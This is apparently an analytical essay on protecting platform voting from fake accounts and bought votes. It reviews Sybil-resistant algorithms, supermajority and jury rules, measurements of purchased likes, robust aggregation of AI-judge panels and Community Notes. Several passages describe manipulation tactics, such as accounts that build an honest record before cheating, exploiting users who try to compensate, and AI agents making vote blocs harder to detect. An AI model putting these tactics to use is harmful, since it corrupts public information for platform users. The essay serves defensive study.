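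In simulations on data from YouTube and other social networks, SumUp limited false votes to about one per link and collected more than 90 per cent of honest votes, as long as fewer than 1 per cent of honest users voted. Tran and colleagues also applied it to Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. SumUp flagged hundreds of stories that Digg had marked as popular. After checking a sample by hand, they judged that at least half of the flagged stories showed strong evidence of fake accounts.

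Even one fake vote per link can be too many, because often only 1 per cent of users vote on an item, as Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil*. On a platform with a million users who have ten links each, an operator who took over 1,000 real accounts would gain about 10,000 links, and so enough votes to match the 10,000 honest voters.

### Accounts that save up a good record

Any system that rewards accuracy gives operators of fake accounts a reason to vote honestly for a while and cheat later. For example, the best of Cao and colleagues' seven candidates could be a fake account that reached its error rate of 0.1 by voting honestly, but votes wrong on the one post its operator cares about.

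| Voting rule | Error if the best candidate is honest | Error if that account cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Best five, equal votes | 7.0% | 26.1% |
| All seven, equal votes | 8.5% | 25.3% |
| All seven, Nitzan–Paroush weights | 5.7% | 40.4% |

The weighted vote is the most accurate while everyone is honest, but it also loses the most accuracy when the account betrays that trust, because the account has the most influence under it. A good record also reduces the number of accounts an operator needs to swing the vote. Against 100 honest voters who are each right 80 per cent of the time, 29 accounts with a record of 95 per cent are enough, compared with about 60 when all votes count equally. The accounts can earn such a record by voting only on easy posts, or by waiting until the result is clear and joining the majority.

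An account's weight also falls slowly after it starts casting false votes. An account with 95 correct answers out of 100 has a weight of 2.77 under the formula for equally likely starting values. It could cast 18 false votes, all detected by the platform, and still have the same weight as a typical honest voter with an accuracy of 0.8. Giving more weight to recent votes would make its weight fall sooner, but would also make honest voters' weights depend more on luck. If the platform infers the correct answers from the votes themselves, a successful attack improves the fake accounts' records and damages those of the honest voters who opposed them.

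*Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) describes "crafty" adversaries who answer wrongly only on harder questions, where honest people often err too. Test questions with known answers can help expose them, but only if some of the questions are hard. The methods for colluding groups don't solve the problem of selective cheating either. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method would probably keep an account that cheats on only one post in 1,000. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the platform rates a small random sample of items after everyone else has voted, so cheats can't know which items it will check. But the sample will probably miss a single dangerous post, and the method's guarantee still allows a small share of bad items.

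SumUp uses only negative feedback, so correct votes on posts that an operator doesn't care about earn no extra influence. When the collector reports a false vote, SumUp penalises every link on the vote's path, because the operator could easily replace the account that cast it. Links with too many penalties can no longer carry votes. An operator can still build up links, instead of a record of correct votes, and use them all on one post before any penalty applies.

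Yu and colleagues built DSybil to limit what such accounts can do. It recommends posts to one user, called Alice, and keeps a trust score for every voter based on how useful that voter has been to her. DSybil recommends a post if its voters' combined trust reaches a threshold. If no post qualifies, it recommends one at random. When a random recommendation is good, the trust of everyone who voted for it doubles, and new voters share a small starting amount. When any recommendation is bad, its voters lose half their trust.

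An account earns no trust by voting for a good post that already had so much trusted support that Alice would have followed those voters anyway. A trial period wouldn't offer this protection, because a fake account could vote for ten obviously good posts, pass the trial and then cheat.

Fake accounts can still gain from cheating under DSybil. With the settings that Yu and colleagues chose, one useful recommendation can give them enough trust for up to three bad ones. DSybil limits the damage because honest voters who share Alice's taste also gain trust from random recommendations. Once a few of them have enough, DSybil rarely needs to recommend at random, so the fake accounts have few chances to gain more. Yu and colleagues prove that the total number of bad recommendations grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake voters per post, and that no system could do fundamentally better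 in their setting. In simulations based on a year of Digg data, 12 per cent of recommendations were bad even with ten billion fake voters on every story. The figure fell to 4 per cent if Alice had used DSybil for a month before the attack.

These results depend on Alice reporting honestly whether each recommendation was good. DSybil also only has to find her some good posts, so it can leave many others unjudged. A platform that must decide whether a particular post is accurate can't skip it, and attackers may have built up the accounts with the best records in order to mislead the platform about that post.

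## Voting rules that tolerate unidentified false votes

Fake accounts can build up an honest record before they cheat, so a platform may prefer not to judge individual accounts. It can instead choose a voting rule, or a way of drawing voters, that gives acceptable results when some accounts are fake and the platform doesn't know which. Most of these methods require an estimate of how many votes are false, which the platform could get by closely investigating a random sample of accounts.

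### Supermajorities that protect the status quo

Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that every vote on a proposal is a choice between a change and the status quo, and that voters should always be able to choose the status quo. If a city offers three new sites for its hospital, for instance, the ballot should also include the present one. In work with Gal Shahaf, they used the status quo as a defence against fake accounts. If the votes leave doubt about whether most real voters want a change, the status quo remains.

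Suppose that a share *f* of all votes are false and a proposal gets a share *v* of the total. At worst, every false vote supports it, and authentic supporters then make up only *v* − *f* of the total. Half of the authentic votes would be (1 − *f*)/2. Most authentic voters therefore support the proposal whenever *v* − *f* is greater than (1 − *f*)/2, which gives the rule

$$v>\frac{1+f}{2}$$

If 20 per cent of votes are false, a change needs more than 60 per cent of all votes to pass. The platform can get the same result by adding one imaginary vote for the status quo for each false vote it expects, then taking a simple majority.

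The false votes may also oppose a change that real voters want. Even if all real voters support it, they supply only 1 − *f* of the votes, which exceeds the required (1 + *f*)/2 only if *f* is below one third. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, prove that no other rule can do better without telling false votes from real ones.

An example with 90 votes, 30 of them false, shows why. Suppose 60 votes support a change and 30 oppose it. The 60 supporters could be all the authentic voters, so a rule that lets authentic voters make changes has to accept the change. But they could be 30 authentic voters and 30 fake accounts, with the other 30 authentic voters opposed, in which case the change lacks an authentic majority and the rule should reject it. The totals are the same in both cases, so no rule can get both right.

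Abstention makes the limit stricter. Suppose that three real voters all oppose a change, but two of them don't vote, and two fake accounts support it. The change wins by two votes to one. Let σ be the fake accounts' share of everyone who could vote, and μ the share who are real but abstain. Meir and colleagues prove that a rule can both protect authentic voters and let them make changes only if

$$3\sigma+2\mu<1$$

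This condition is very demanding because it allows for the worst case, in which all abstainers oppose the change. It would fail even without fake accounts in one participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible voters took part.

If the real voters who take part are a random sample of all real voters, the condition becomes 3σ + μ < 1. In other words, fewer than a third of the votes cast must be false, however low the turnout. Real users who vote on a post are probably not a random sample, because admirers and opponents of its author are more likely to vote than people who don't care.

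### What the protection costs

Meir and colleagues' rule protects what authentic voters want, which may be wrong. They don't assume that there is a correct answer. To see how the rule affects correctness, suppose that the status quo is to leave a post alone and the change is to promote it. Even if every fake account upvotes a bad post, a large crowd can promote it only if the authentic voters' competence is below one half.

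Good posts pay for this protection. If every fake account downvotes a good post, its upvotes make up (1 − *f*)*p* of the total, so the crowd promotes it only if

$$p>\frac{1+f}{2(1-f)}$$

When 20 per cent of votes are false, authentic competence must be above 0.75. A simple majority would need only 0.625.

| False votes | Support required | Competence needed to promote a good post | Competence needed to reject a bad post | Competence needed for either under a simple majority |
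|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

In a small vote, the 60 per cent rule can reject most good posts. With 80 authentic voters of competence 0.7 and 20 fake accounts that always vote wrong, a simple majority promotes about 91 per cent of good posts and 6 per cent of bad ones. The 60 per cent rule promotes almost no bad posts, but only about 14 per cent of good ones.

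The rule can also block good posts when nobody attacks. If the platform expects 20 per cent false votes and there are none, a large honest crowd with a competence of 0.55 will promote no good posts, although a simple majority rule would promote nearly all of them.

A supermajority therefore makes sense when a wrong change does much more harm than a missed one, but less sense when the attacker wants things to stay as they are. If users vote on whether to remove a hoax, for example, a higher threshold makes removal harder and helps whoever posted it. The result also depends only on how many people support the change, whereas bridging rules depend on whether people who usually disagree support the same post.

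### Drawing a small jury at random

*A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that authors stake money on the accuracy of what they publish. Anyone who disputes a claim must stake the same amount, and a jury decides who is right. The winner and the jurors share most of the loser's stake.

To show that the system can resist collusion, they calculate the probability that colluders form a majority of a randomly drawn jury. If colluders make up a share *f* of a large pool, this probability for a jury of *n* is at most

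$$e^{-2n\left(\frac12-f\right)^2}$$

With 10 per cent colluders and 21 jurors, the bound is about 0.1 per cent, and the exact probability is 1.3 in a million. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that a jury of 21 is enough if up to 5 per cent of the pool may be dishonest, and a jury of 31 if up to 20 per cent may be. They see little benefit in juries larger than 41.

Colluders can win without a majority of their own, because some honest jurors vote wrong by mistake. Suppose 10 per cent of the pool always votes wrong and honest jurors are right with probability 0.6. A randomly drawn juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

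| Jurors | Colluders alone form a majority | Jury right, no colluders | Jury right, 10% always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 in 10,000 | 75% | 61% |
| 21 | 1.3 in a million | 83% | 64% |
| 41 | less than 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 70% |
| 101 | less than 1 in 10 billion | 98% | 79% |

The jury of 21 is wrong more than a third of the time, although colluders almost never control it. Counting everyone's votes works better here, since the majority in a crowd of 1,000 with the same 10 per cent of always-wrong accounts is right about 99.6 per cent of the time. A random draw leaves the expected share of false votes unchanged but discards most of the honest votes that would have outnumbered them.

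Random selection helps if an attacker would otherwise send many accounts to one post. Suppose a platform has a million users, 10,000 of them fake, and a typical post attracts 100 honest voters, each with a competence of 0.6. In an open vote, the attacker can send 200 fake accounts to a bad post and is certain to win. A random jury of 21 would contain a fake account about one time in five, and would reach the right verdict about 81 per cent of the time.

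The jurors Barbosa and colleagues propose should also be more competent than people who press a like button. They must read the evidence and explain their verdict in writing, and they lose a deposit if other users rate their work poorly. If this raised honest jurors' competence to 0.8, a jury of 21 would be right about 98 per cent of the time even if 10 per cent of jurors always voted wrongly. Barbosa and colleagues haven't tested whether these requirements would raise competence that much.

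The proposal's bound assumes that every member of the pool is equally likely to serve, but the system favours jurors with good reputations. This weakens the guarantee, because colluders who build up such reputations could make up a larger share of the juries than of the users.

The proposal would also need many more jurors than Barbosa and colleagues estimate. They calculate that X could handle 104,000 disputes an hour with 547,000 jurors who each give two hours a day, but they divide the juror-hours needed every hour by the hours each juror gives per day. With 21 jurors spending half an hour on each dispute, X would need about 13 million jurors.

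### Discarding extreme scores

When people give scores instead of yes-or-no votes, a few extreme scores can shift the average a long way. Suppose eight honest judges give a performance 46, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52 and 54 points out of 100, and two bribed judges each give it 100. The average rises from 50 to 60. A truncated mean drops the two highest and two lowest scores and averages the rest, which gives 51.

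Guo and Kong (2024) prove in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that a version of this method is the best possible in one setting. Each of *n* experts reports yes or no, and *k* of them are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest reports and collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The goal is a probability forecast that minimizes the worst-case gap between its expected error and the lowest expected error achievable by someone who knew the honest reports and their correlations.

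If *x* experts report yes, and *x* is between *k* and *n* − *k*, the best forecast is

$$\frac{x-k}{n-2k}$$

With 100 reports, ten adversaries and 60 reports of yes, the formula gives 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. The forecast stays moderate because the honest experts may share the same errors, so even a clear lead can be weak evidence. The formula requires the number of adversaries, and Guo and Kong find that a mistake in that number adds error roughly in proportion to its size.

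A platform that only has to decide whether a post is good gains nothing from this method, because dropping ten votes from each side turns 60 to 40 into 50 to 30, and the same side still wins. In an experiment, Guo and Kong combined 100 image classifiers with adversaries that always contradicted the majority of the honest classifiers. A yes-or-no version of their method and a simple majority were both right about 96 per cent of the time.

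Their proof also holds only while the share of adversaries is below a limit. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and honest experts have competence *p* on each, that limit is 1 − 1/(2*p*), the same share at which always-wrong accounts defeat a simple majority. When adversaries make up a large enough share, the best forecast does not use the reports at all.

### Panels of AI judges

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, apply the same idea to panels of language models that score the answers of other AI systems. A judge typically gives several scores, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the usual practice is to average them across the panel. But judges sometimes fail badly. If a judge's output is unreadable, for example, the software may record zero for all its scores. This happened in 0.6 per cent of cases on one benchmark and 3.4 per cent on another, where the smallest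 judge failed in 33 per cent of cases.

Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert z-y_i\rVert$$

Suppose three judges score an answer 2.5 for both helpfulness and correctness, and a fourth scores it 0 for helpfulness and 5 for correctness. The averages are about 1.9 and 3.1, while the geometric median stays at 2.5 for both. Unlike the truncated mean, the geometric median doesn't require an estimate of how many judges have failed.

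The main guarantee assumes that properly working judges are right on average and rarely far off, that judges are independent given the true scores, and that on average fewer than half of all scores are corrupt. Every method needs some such limit on corruption, because a corrupt majority can imitate honest judges.

The limit is one half only if the judges are accurate, and it is lower otherwise. With yes-or-no votes, the geometric median is the majority's answer, so it fails at the same share of always-wrong accounts as a simple majority.

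Small panels are also less secure than the limit suggests. The geometric median of three judges' scores can withstand one bad score but not two. If each judge fails independently 30 per cent of the time, at least two fail in about 22 per cent of cases.

In practice the judges aren't independent. Acharya and colleagues measured how often judges were close to the reference scores in the same cases, and found correlations between 0.45 and 0.53. Three such judges are worth only about one and a half independent ones. They extend their theorem to correlated judges and prove that its error bound holds with probability at least

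$$1-\frac{1}{\beta^2N_{\text{eff}}}$$

where *N*<sub>eff</sub> is the effective number of judges and β is a safety margin below one half. They describe this as still informative, but at the correlations they measured it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Adding judges wouldn't help, because the effective number can never exceed about 2.2.

The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. When Acharya and colleagues replaced scores with random extremes, the geometric median did about 19 per cent better than the average. With 30 per cent of scores corrupted in this way, a panel of three small models also beat a single model with 18 times as many parameters, which had 1.31 times the panel's error. When the errors were only ordinary random noise, averaging did better, as expected from theory.

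### Voters who cancel out partisans

Voters themselves may be able to correct for biased votes. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) models an election between two candidates, one of whom is better for independent voters. Partisans always vote for their own candidate. Only some independents know which candidate is better.

An uninformed independent's vote matters only if it changes the result. Suppose that the status quo is 90 per cent likely to be better than the alternative, and that all the uninformed independents vote for it. If there are no partisans, only people who know that the alternative is better will vote for it. One more uninformed vote for the status quo can therefore change the result only when the alternative is better, even though the status quo usually is. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the swing voter's curse. Uninformed independents can avoid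 it by abstaining, which leaves the decision to informed voters.

If one candidate has more partisans, some uninformed independents do better to vote for the other candidate and cancel the difference. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the partisans' shares of the electorate, with *p*₀ the larger, and let *pᵢ* be the independents' share, of whom a fraction *q* are informed. In a large electorate, the fraction of uninformed independents who vote for the candidate with fewer partisans is

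$$\frac{p_0-p_1}{p_i(1-q)}$$

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, the two partisan groups make up 36 and 28 per cent of the electorate and independents the other 36 per cent. One independent in ten is informed. About a quarter of the uninformed independents vote to close the eight-point gap between the partisan groups, and the rest abstain. The informed voters, fewer than 4 per cent of the electorate, then decide the election.

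Accounts that upvote everything are partisans of this kind. Suppose a post receives 100 such upvotes, 60 honest users know whether it is good, and 200 honest users don't. If the 200 know about the fake upvotes, 100 of them downvote and the other 100 abstain. A good post then wins by 160 votes to 100, and a bad one loses by the same margin. In a large electorate like this, honest users can get the right answer as long as they outnumber the fake accounts, even if few of them are informed.

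The downvoters do manually what Meir and colleagues' rule does by adding imaginary votes for the status quo. Both methods require someone to know roughly how many false votes there are.

### When the infiltration is hidden

Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume that everybody knows the expected share of each kind of voter. In their model, if nobody suspects any fake upvotes, all 200 uninformed users will abstain. The 100 fake accounts then outvote the 60 informed users on every bad post.

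The estimate doesn't have to be exact. In this example, the result is right as long as the number of users who downvote to compensate differs from the number of fake upvotes by less than 60, the number of informed voters. If 100 users compensate, the result is right with anywhere from 41 to 159 fake upvotes. But with only 20 fake upvotes, good posts lose by 100 votes to 80, so overestimating the number of fake votes can do as much harm as failing to notice them.

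Voters may also compensate too little. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, the first experimental test of the model, varied the share of partisans and found that participants adjusted their votes much as the theory predicts, though not completely. Users of a real platform would find this harder, because they would have to estimate the number of fake accounts themselves and guess how many other users were already compensating.

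Compensating for fake votes works only when their direction is known. If the 100 fake accounts always vote wrong, they upvote bad posts and downvote good ones. Extra downvotes then offset the fake votes on bad posts but add to them on good posts.

Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, add voters who want the worse candidate to win. In one of their examples, 30 per cent of the electorate are partisans of one candidate and 1 per cent are partisans of the other. Of the rest, 35 per cent of the electorate want the better candidate to win and 34 per cent want the worse one to win, and one in ten voters in each of these two groups knows which candidate is better. More than one outcome is then stable, meaning that no voter would gain by changing their vote.

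In one outcome, the better candidate narrowly wins, even when 64 per cent of the electorate would prefer the other. Kim and Fey count this as a failure and show that the share of dissatisfied voters can be as high as two thirds. For an honest crowd on a platform, it would be a success, because the dissatisfied voters are partisans and saboteurs. But in their analysis, the same electorate can also produce a second outcome, in which the candidate with more partisans wins by 64 to 36 even when that candidate is worse.

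An operator who controlled both the partisans and the saboteurs could instruct them to produce the second outcome. The operator can also exploit honest users' attempts to compensate. If a platform announces that about 100 accounts upvote everything, honest users may start to downvote to offset them. The operator can then switch those accounts to downvoting, and a good post with 60 informed upvotes will get 200 downvotes, half of them from honest users.

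## False votes on real platforms

Several rules that tolerate fake accounts require an estimate of how many votes are false. Researchers have measured how cheap false votes are to buy and how long platforms leave them in place, but these measurements don't show what share of votes is false.

### One hundred likes for 3.85 dollars

In April 2022, Jahn and colleagues bought 100 Twitter likes from a website for $3.85 and used them on a tweet with the hashtag #dkpol, which Danish politicians, journalists and citizens use to discuss politics. The tweet was plainly a test and had nothing to do with politics, and the account that posted it had almost no contacts or activity. The tweet still rose to the top of the hashtag's "Top" feed and stayed there for several hours.

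They saw this ranking while logged out or using a new profile, so established users may have seen a different one. The test also relied on a single purchase, and it measured how likes affect a ranking but not how they affect readers.

Nearly all of the tweet's likes were presumably false, whatever the share of false likes on Twitter as a whole. An attacker has to pass the threshold only on the posts that matter to them, so a low average share of false votes across a platform is weak evidence that any one post is below it.

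At that price, enough always-wrong votes to cancel the correct answer's expected lead among 1,000 authentic voters would cost $3.85 if the voters' competence is 0.55, and about $23 if it is 0.8.

### Thirty days of Danish likes

From 25 May 2022, Jahn and Rendsvig collected likes under the same hashtag for 30 days. Twitter revealed only the 100 most recent likers of any tweet and allowed 75 such requests every 15 minutes. Their script therefore searched for new tweets every five minutes, tracked each one for 48 hours, and requested the likers of up to 36 tweets that had gained the most likes since its last request. At the end, it requested the likers of every tweet with at least ten likes once more. Based on the public like counts, the script missed more than a tenth of the likers on only about 3 per cent of the tweets they checked.

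The data cover 47,714 users and 13,243 tweets. Jahn and Rendsvig ignored the timing of the likes and grouped users only if they had liked exactly the same tweets. Fifty groups had at least 50 members each and together contained 13,018 users, or 27 per cent of the total. Jahn and Rendsvig had also bought likes for their own test tweets, and the accounts that delivered them fell into separate groups, as they should.

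The 27 per cent is not an infiltration share, because an ordinary popular tweet could also produce a large group of users with identical records. Most of the users in these groups liked only one tweet, and a few liked two. The largest group is 3,217 users who all liked the same tweet and nothing else. If 10,000 people like a tweet that spreads beyond the hashtag's regular readers, and a third of them like nothing else under the hashtag that month, more than 3,000 users will have identical records.

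Jahn and Rendsvig nevertheless find the larger groups suspicious. They assume that, without coordination, each further user has a 95 per cent chance of matching the first. The probability that all 60 users in a group match is then 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 per cent. They call these probabilities fictitious but the assumption charitable. I don't think it is charitable enough, because it ignores how few tweets most people like and how unevenly likes are spread. They do say that correlation doesn't prove coordination, and that their method should lead to further checks, not a verdict on anyone.

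The method can also miss bought likes. If a seller made each account like a few other tweets at random, the records would no longer match exactly.

These records also contain far fewer votes per account than the 500 in the simulation that tested jury selection, and clustering can't reveal much about an account from a single like.

### How long bought votes last

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports a larger test by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Between September and November 2025, the centre bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 of its own non-political posts on seven platforms. What the sellers delivered included 37,814 likes. The researchers identified 30,011 accounts that had taken part, then checked what the platforms removed.

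| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% |

The TikTok figure for engagement is uncertain, because the centre's report gives 68 per cent in one place and 83 per cent in another.

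On average the platforms removed half of the fake accounts, up from 13 per cent in the 2024 test. But removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its votes. VKontakte, a Russian network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place.

Even a false vote that a platform removes may already have influenced other voters. About three quarters of the engagement arrived within 72 hours. Under #dkpol, Jahn and Rendsvig found that liking stopped within 48 hours on almost every tweet. A platform that deletes a false like three weeks later corrects the total after nearly all the real users have seen it and voted.

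When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed the fake activity on posts that the researchers showed it, but not on the others.

### The price of an account

A fake account usually needs a phone number, because many platforms text a one-time code before they activate an account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* describes the trade in these verifications as central to online manipulation. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices daily for more than 500 platforms in every country, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Min (2025) reported for Euronews that the cheapest verifications cost about 8 cents.

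That price covers verifying an account, which can then vote on any number of posts until the platform removes it, so the cost per vote can be much lower. Ready-made accounts can cost even less. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found Instagram accounts for about one euro cent and VKontakte accounts for about 72 cents.

Prices for fake engagement vary widely. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could buy 156,000 fake views on X for 10 euros. Surfshark's *Fake engagement* (2026), a price survey by a company that sells security software, lists 1,000 fake views at 1.40 dollars, roughly twenty times as much per view.

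Sellers' earnings give some idea of the size of the market. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which traced cryptocurrency payments for the NATO centre, estimated that one Russia-based seller received about 265,000 dollars between November 2023 and November 2025. If customers had spent all of it on likes at the 2022 price, they would have bought about 6.9 million. That would swamp a feed the size of #dkpol many times over, but would not necessarily affect the average on a large platform. The real number could be very different, because sellers also offer views and followers, and investigators could fully trace only four of the ten payments they examined.

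### Accounts, posts and votes

Most published figures on fake activity count accounts or posts, but the threshold applies to the share of votes that are false. Twitter, for example, used to tell investors that fewer than 5 per cent of its daily users were fake or spam accounts. This was the company's own estimate, and it had a reason to prefer a low figure because advertisers pay for real users. Even if the estimate was correct, the share of false likes could have been much higher or lower. If 5 per cent of accounts are fake and each casts ten times as many votes as a real user, they cast 34 per cent of all votes. If each casts a tenth as many, they cast about 0.5 per cent.

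Counts of deleted accounts are even less informative about votes. Surfshark's *Popular social media deletes 6.3B fake accounts and 11.1B spam content pieces* (2026) adds up the platforms' yearly removals. An account that a platform deletes the day it is created may never have voted, and an operator who replaces each deleted account adds to the total without having more accounts in use.

Reports on the US midterm elections of November 2026 have the same limitation. The New York Times found at least 304 fake pro-Trump TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 videos in which celebrities appear to urge people not to vote for Democrats. A Russian-linked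 bot network posted them on X over two days in September. These figures count accounts and posts, so the number of likes that fake accounts gave to the material could be large or negligible.

View counts can't be treated as votes either. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network of more than two dozen channels. The channels are inauthentic, but many of their viewers may be real people, and watching a video doesn't mean approving of it.

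Definitions of inauthentic accounts also differ. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* counts an account as inauthentic only if it shares pro-China or pro-Russia content, hides any official connection, and is either automated or misrepresents itself. This definition suits a study of foreign propaganda, but it excludes an account that only sells likes to restaurants.

### Estimating the share of false votes

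A platform that investigates a random sample to estimate the infiltration share should sample votes and not accounts, because very active accounts cast more votes. The investigators will make mistakes, however. Suppose they flag a share *h* of false votes and, wrongly, a share *a* of authentic ones. If they flag a share *F* of the whole sample, the infiltration share is

$$f=\frac{F-a}{h-a}$$

Suppose a detection method flags 10 per cent of the sample and catches 80 per cent of false votes. If it also flags 2 per cent of authentic votes, false votes make up 10.3 per cent of the sample. That share is 6.7 per cent if it flags 5 per cent of authentic votes, and zero if it flags 10 per cent. When authentic voters are right 55 per cent of the time and false votes are always wrong, the majority fails once false votes reach 9.1 per cent. A small uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can therefore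 change whether the crowd appears safe.

Buying votes is one way to measure *h*, since the buyer knows those votes are false. But accounts that anyone can hire from a website may be easier to catch than those of a government or a careful private operator. Measuring *a* requires a sample of votes known to be honest. Verifying that a real person cast a vote isn't enough, because real people also sell their likes.

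### Digg's return

Digg, the news site whose old voting data was used to test SumUp and DSybil, is a clear recent case of a voting site that had trouble with bots. It relaunched with a public test version on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot, and closed it about two months later. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts that had undermined voting, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026).

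In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Digg said spammers arrived within hours because links from the site still counted in Google's rankings. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own detection tools and outside ones. The company said "None of it was enough" and that it could no longer trust that its votes were real.

This is Digg's own explanation of its failure, and it doesn't give the share of votes that were false. Mezzell also acknowledged that Digg had not found a place in the market against established rivals. The same number of bots would do less harm on a large platform, which has more honest voters to outnumber them than a new site does. Digg has since returned as an AI news aggregator that tracks influential voices, according to Perez in *Digg relaunches as an AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed*.

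### Networks run by AI

Digg's reference to AI agents raises the question of whether fake accounts now operate without people. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous "AI swarms" were conducting influence operations at scale. They define a swarm as many AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate, divide up tasks and adapt to the response. They expect people and AI to run such operations together first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge and AI supplying volume, translation and variety.

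They based their conclusion on available research, not on measurements of accounts on platforms. A swarm that passed for ordinary users would leave little clear evidence.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used simpler automation to register accounts on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram without human help. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts created this way.

It is hard to tell how autonomous an account is even on Moltbook, a social network where every account is supposed to belong to an AI agent. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) finds that public activity alone can't show whether an agent made its own decision or followed a user's prompt. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people can post through agents' accounts, and cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence.

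Autonomy doesn't change the threshold, but an agent could make a bloc much harder to detect, at little extra cost to the operator, by giving each account its own interests and a plausible voting history.

### Who holds the voting records

Outsiders can see less of the voting now than in 2022. Even then, Jahn and Rendsvig found that Twitter was the only platform whose academic data service identified who liked a post, and its request limits made it practically impossible to follow the largest political hashtags. Twitter also sold a stream of every like on a random tenth of tweets, but this sample couldn't be used to study all the votes in one debate.

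Twitter, now X, ended its free academic access in 2023. In June 2024 it also made likes private, so users can see who liked their own posts but not who liked anyone else's. The totals remain public. An outside researcher could therefore still buy 100 likes and watch a post rise, but could no longer repeat the 30-day study.

The platforms hold the full records, including the time of each vote and technical data that may connect accounts to one operator. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request such data from very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the Act requires platforms to consider manipulation through inauthentic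 use of their service when they assess those risks. The detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

The clustering methods need only a table of votes without users' names, which would expose less about individuals than most other data of this kind. But the table wouldn't show which votes were false. To test a detector on real data, researchers would need some votes they knew to be false. The simplest way to get them is to buy them, which Jahn and Rendsvig acknowledge broke Twitter's rules.

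## Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, X's crowd fact-checking system, is a working alternative to majority voting. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X hides who liked a post, but it releases the ratings and code behind Community Notes, so outsiders can test the system.

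Community Notes began as Birdwatch, a pilot that Twitter launched in January 2021. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes*, a 2026 journal article, reports that the pilot chose notes by their number of helpful ratings, which left it exposed to polarised raters. X now says that a note needs helpful ratings from "enough contributors from different points of view". Meta has adopted X's algorithm, and TikTok and YouTube have launched similar systems.

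### Bridging

Researchers call this approach bridging. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simple version that ranks statements by their lowest level of agreement in any group. If 95 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 30. A statement that 60 per cent of each group agrees with scores 60 and ranks higher, although its average support is slightly lower.

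Such a score can depend on very few people. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) gives an example with two groups of six. One person from each group approves of the same three comments, which nobody else likes. Those three get the highest score, one in six, because no other comment has support in both groups. Community Notes guards against this by requiring a minimum number of ratings.

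The simple version also needs somebody to sort people into groups. Community Notes instead infers their viewpoints from the ratings. It places every rater on a line, so that raters who judge the same notes similarly are close together.

### How the model scores a note

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the core model. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

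$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

The terms have these meanings:

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful;
- *iᵤ* is the rater's leniency;
- *iₙ* is the note's helpfulness, whatever the rater's viewpoint;
- *fᵤfₙ* is the rater's viewpoint times the note's viewpoint, which is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

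The model uses the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model tends to attribute a rating to viewpoint when either could explain it. A note appears in public only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

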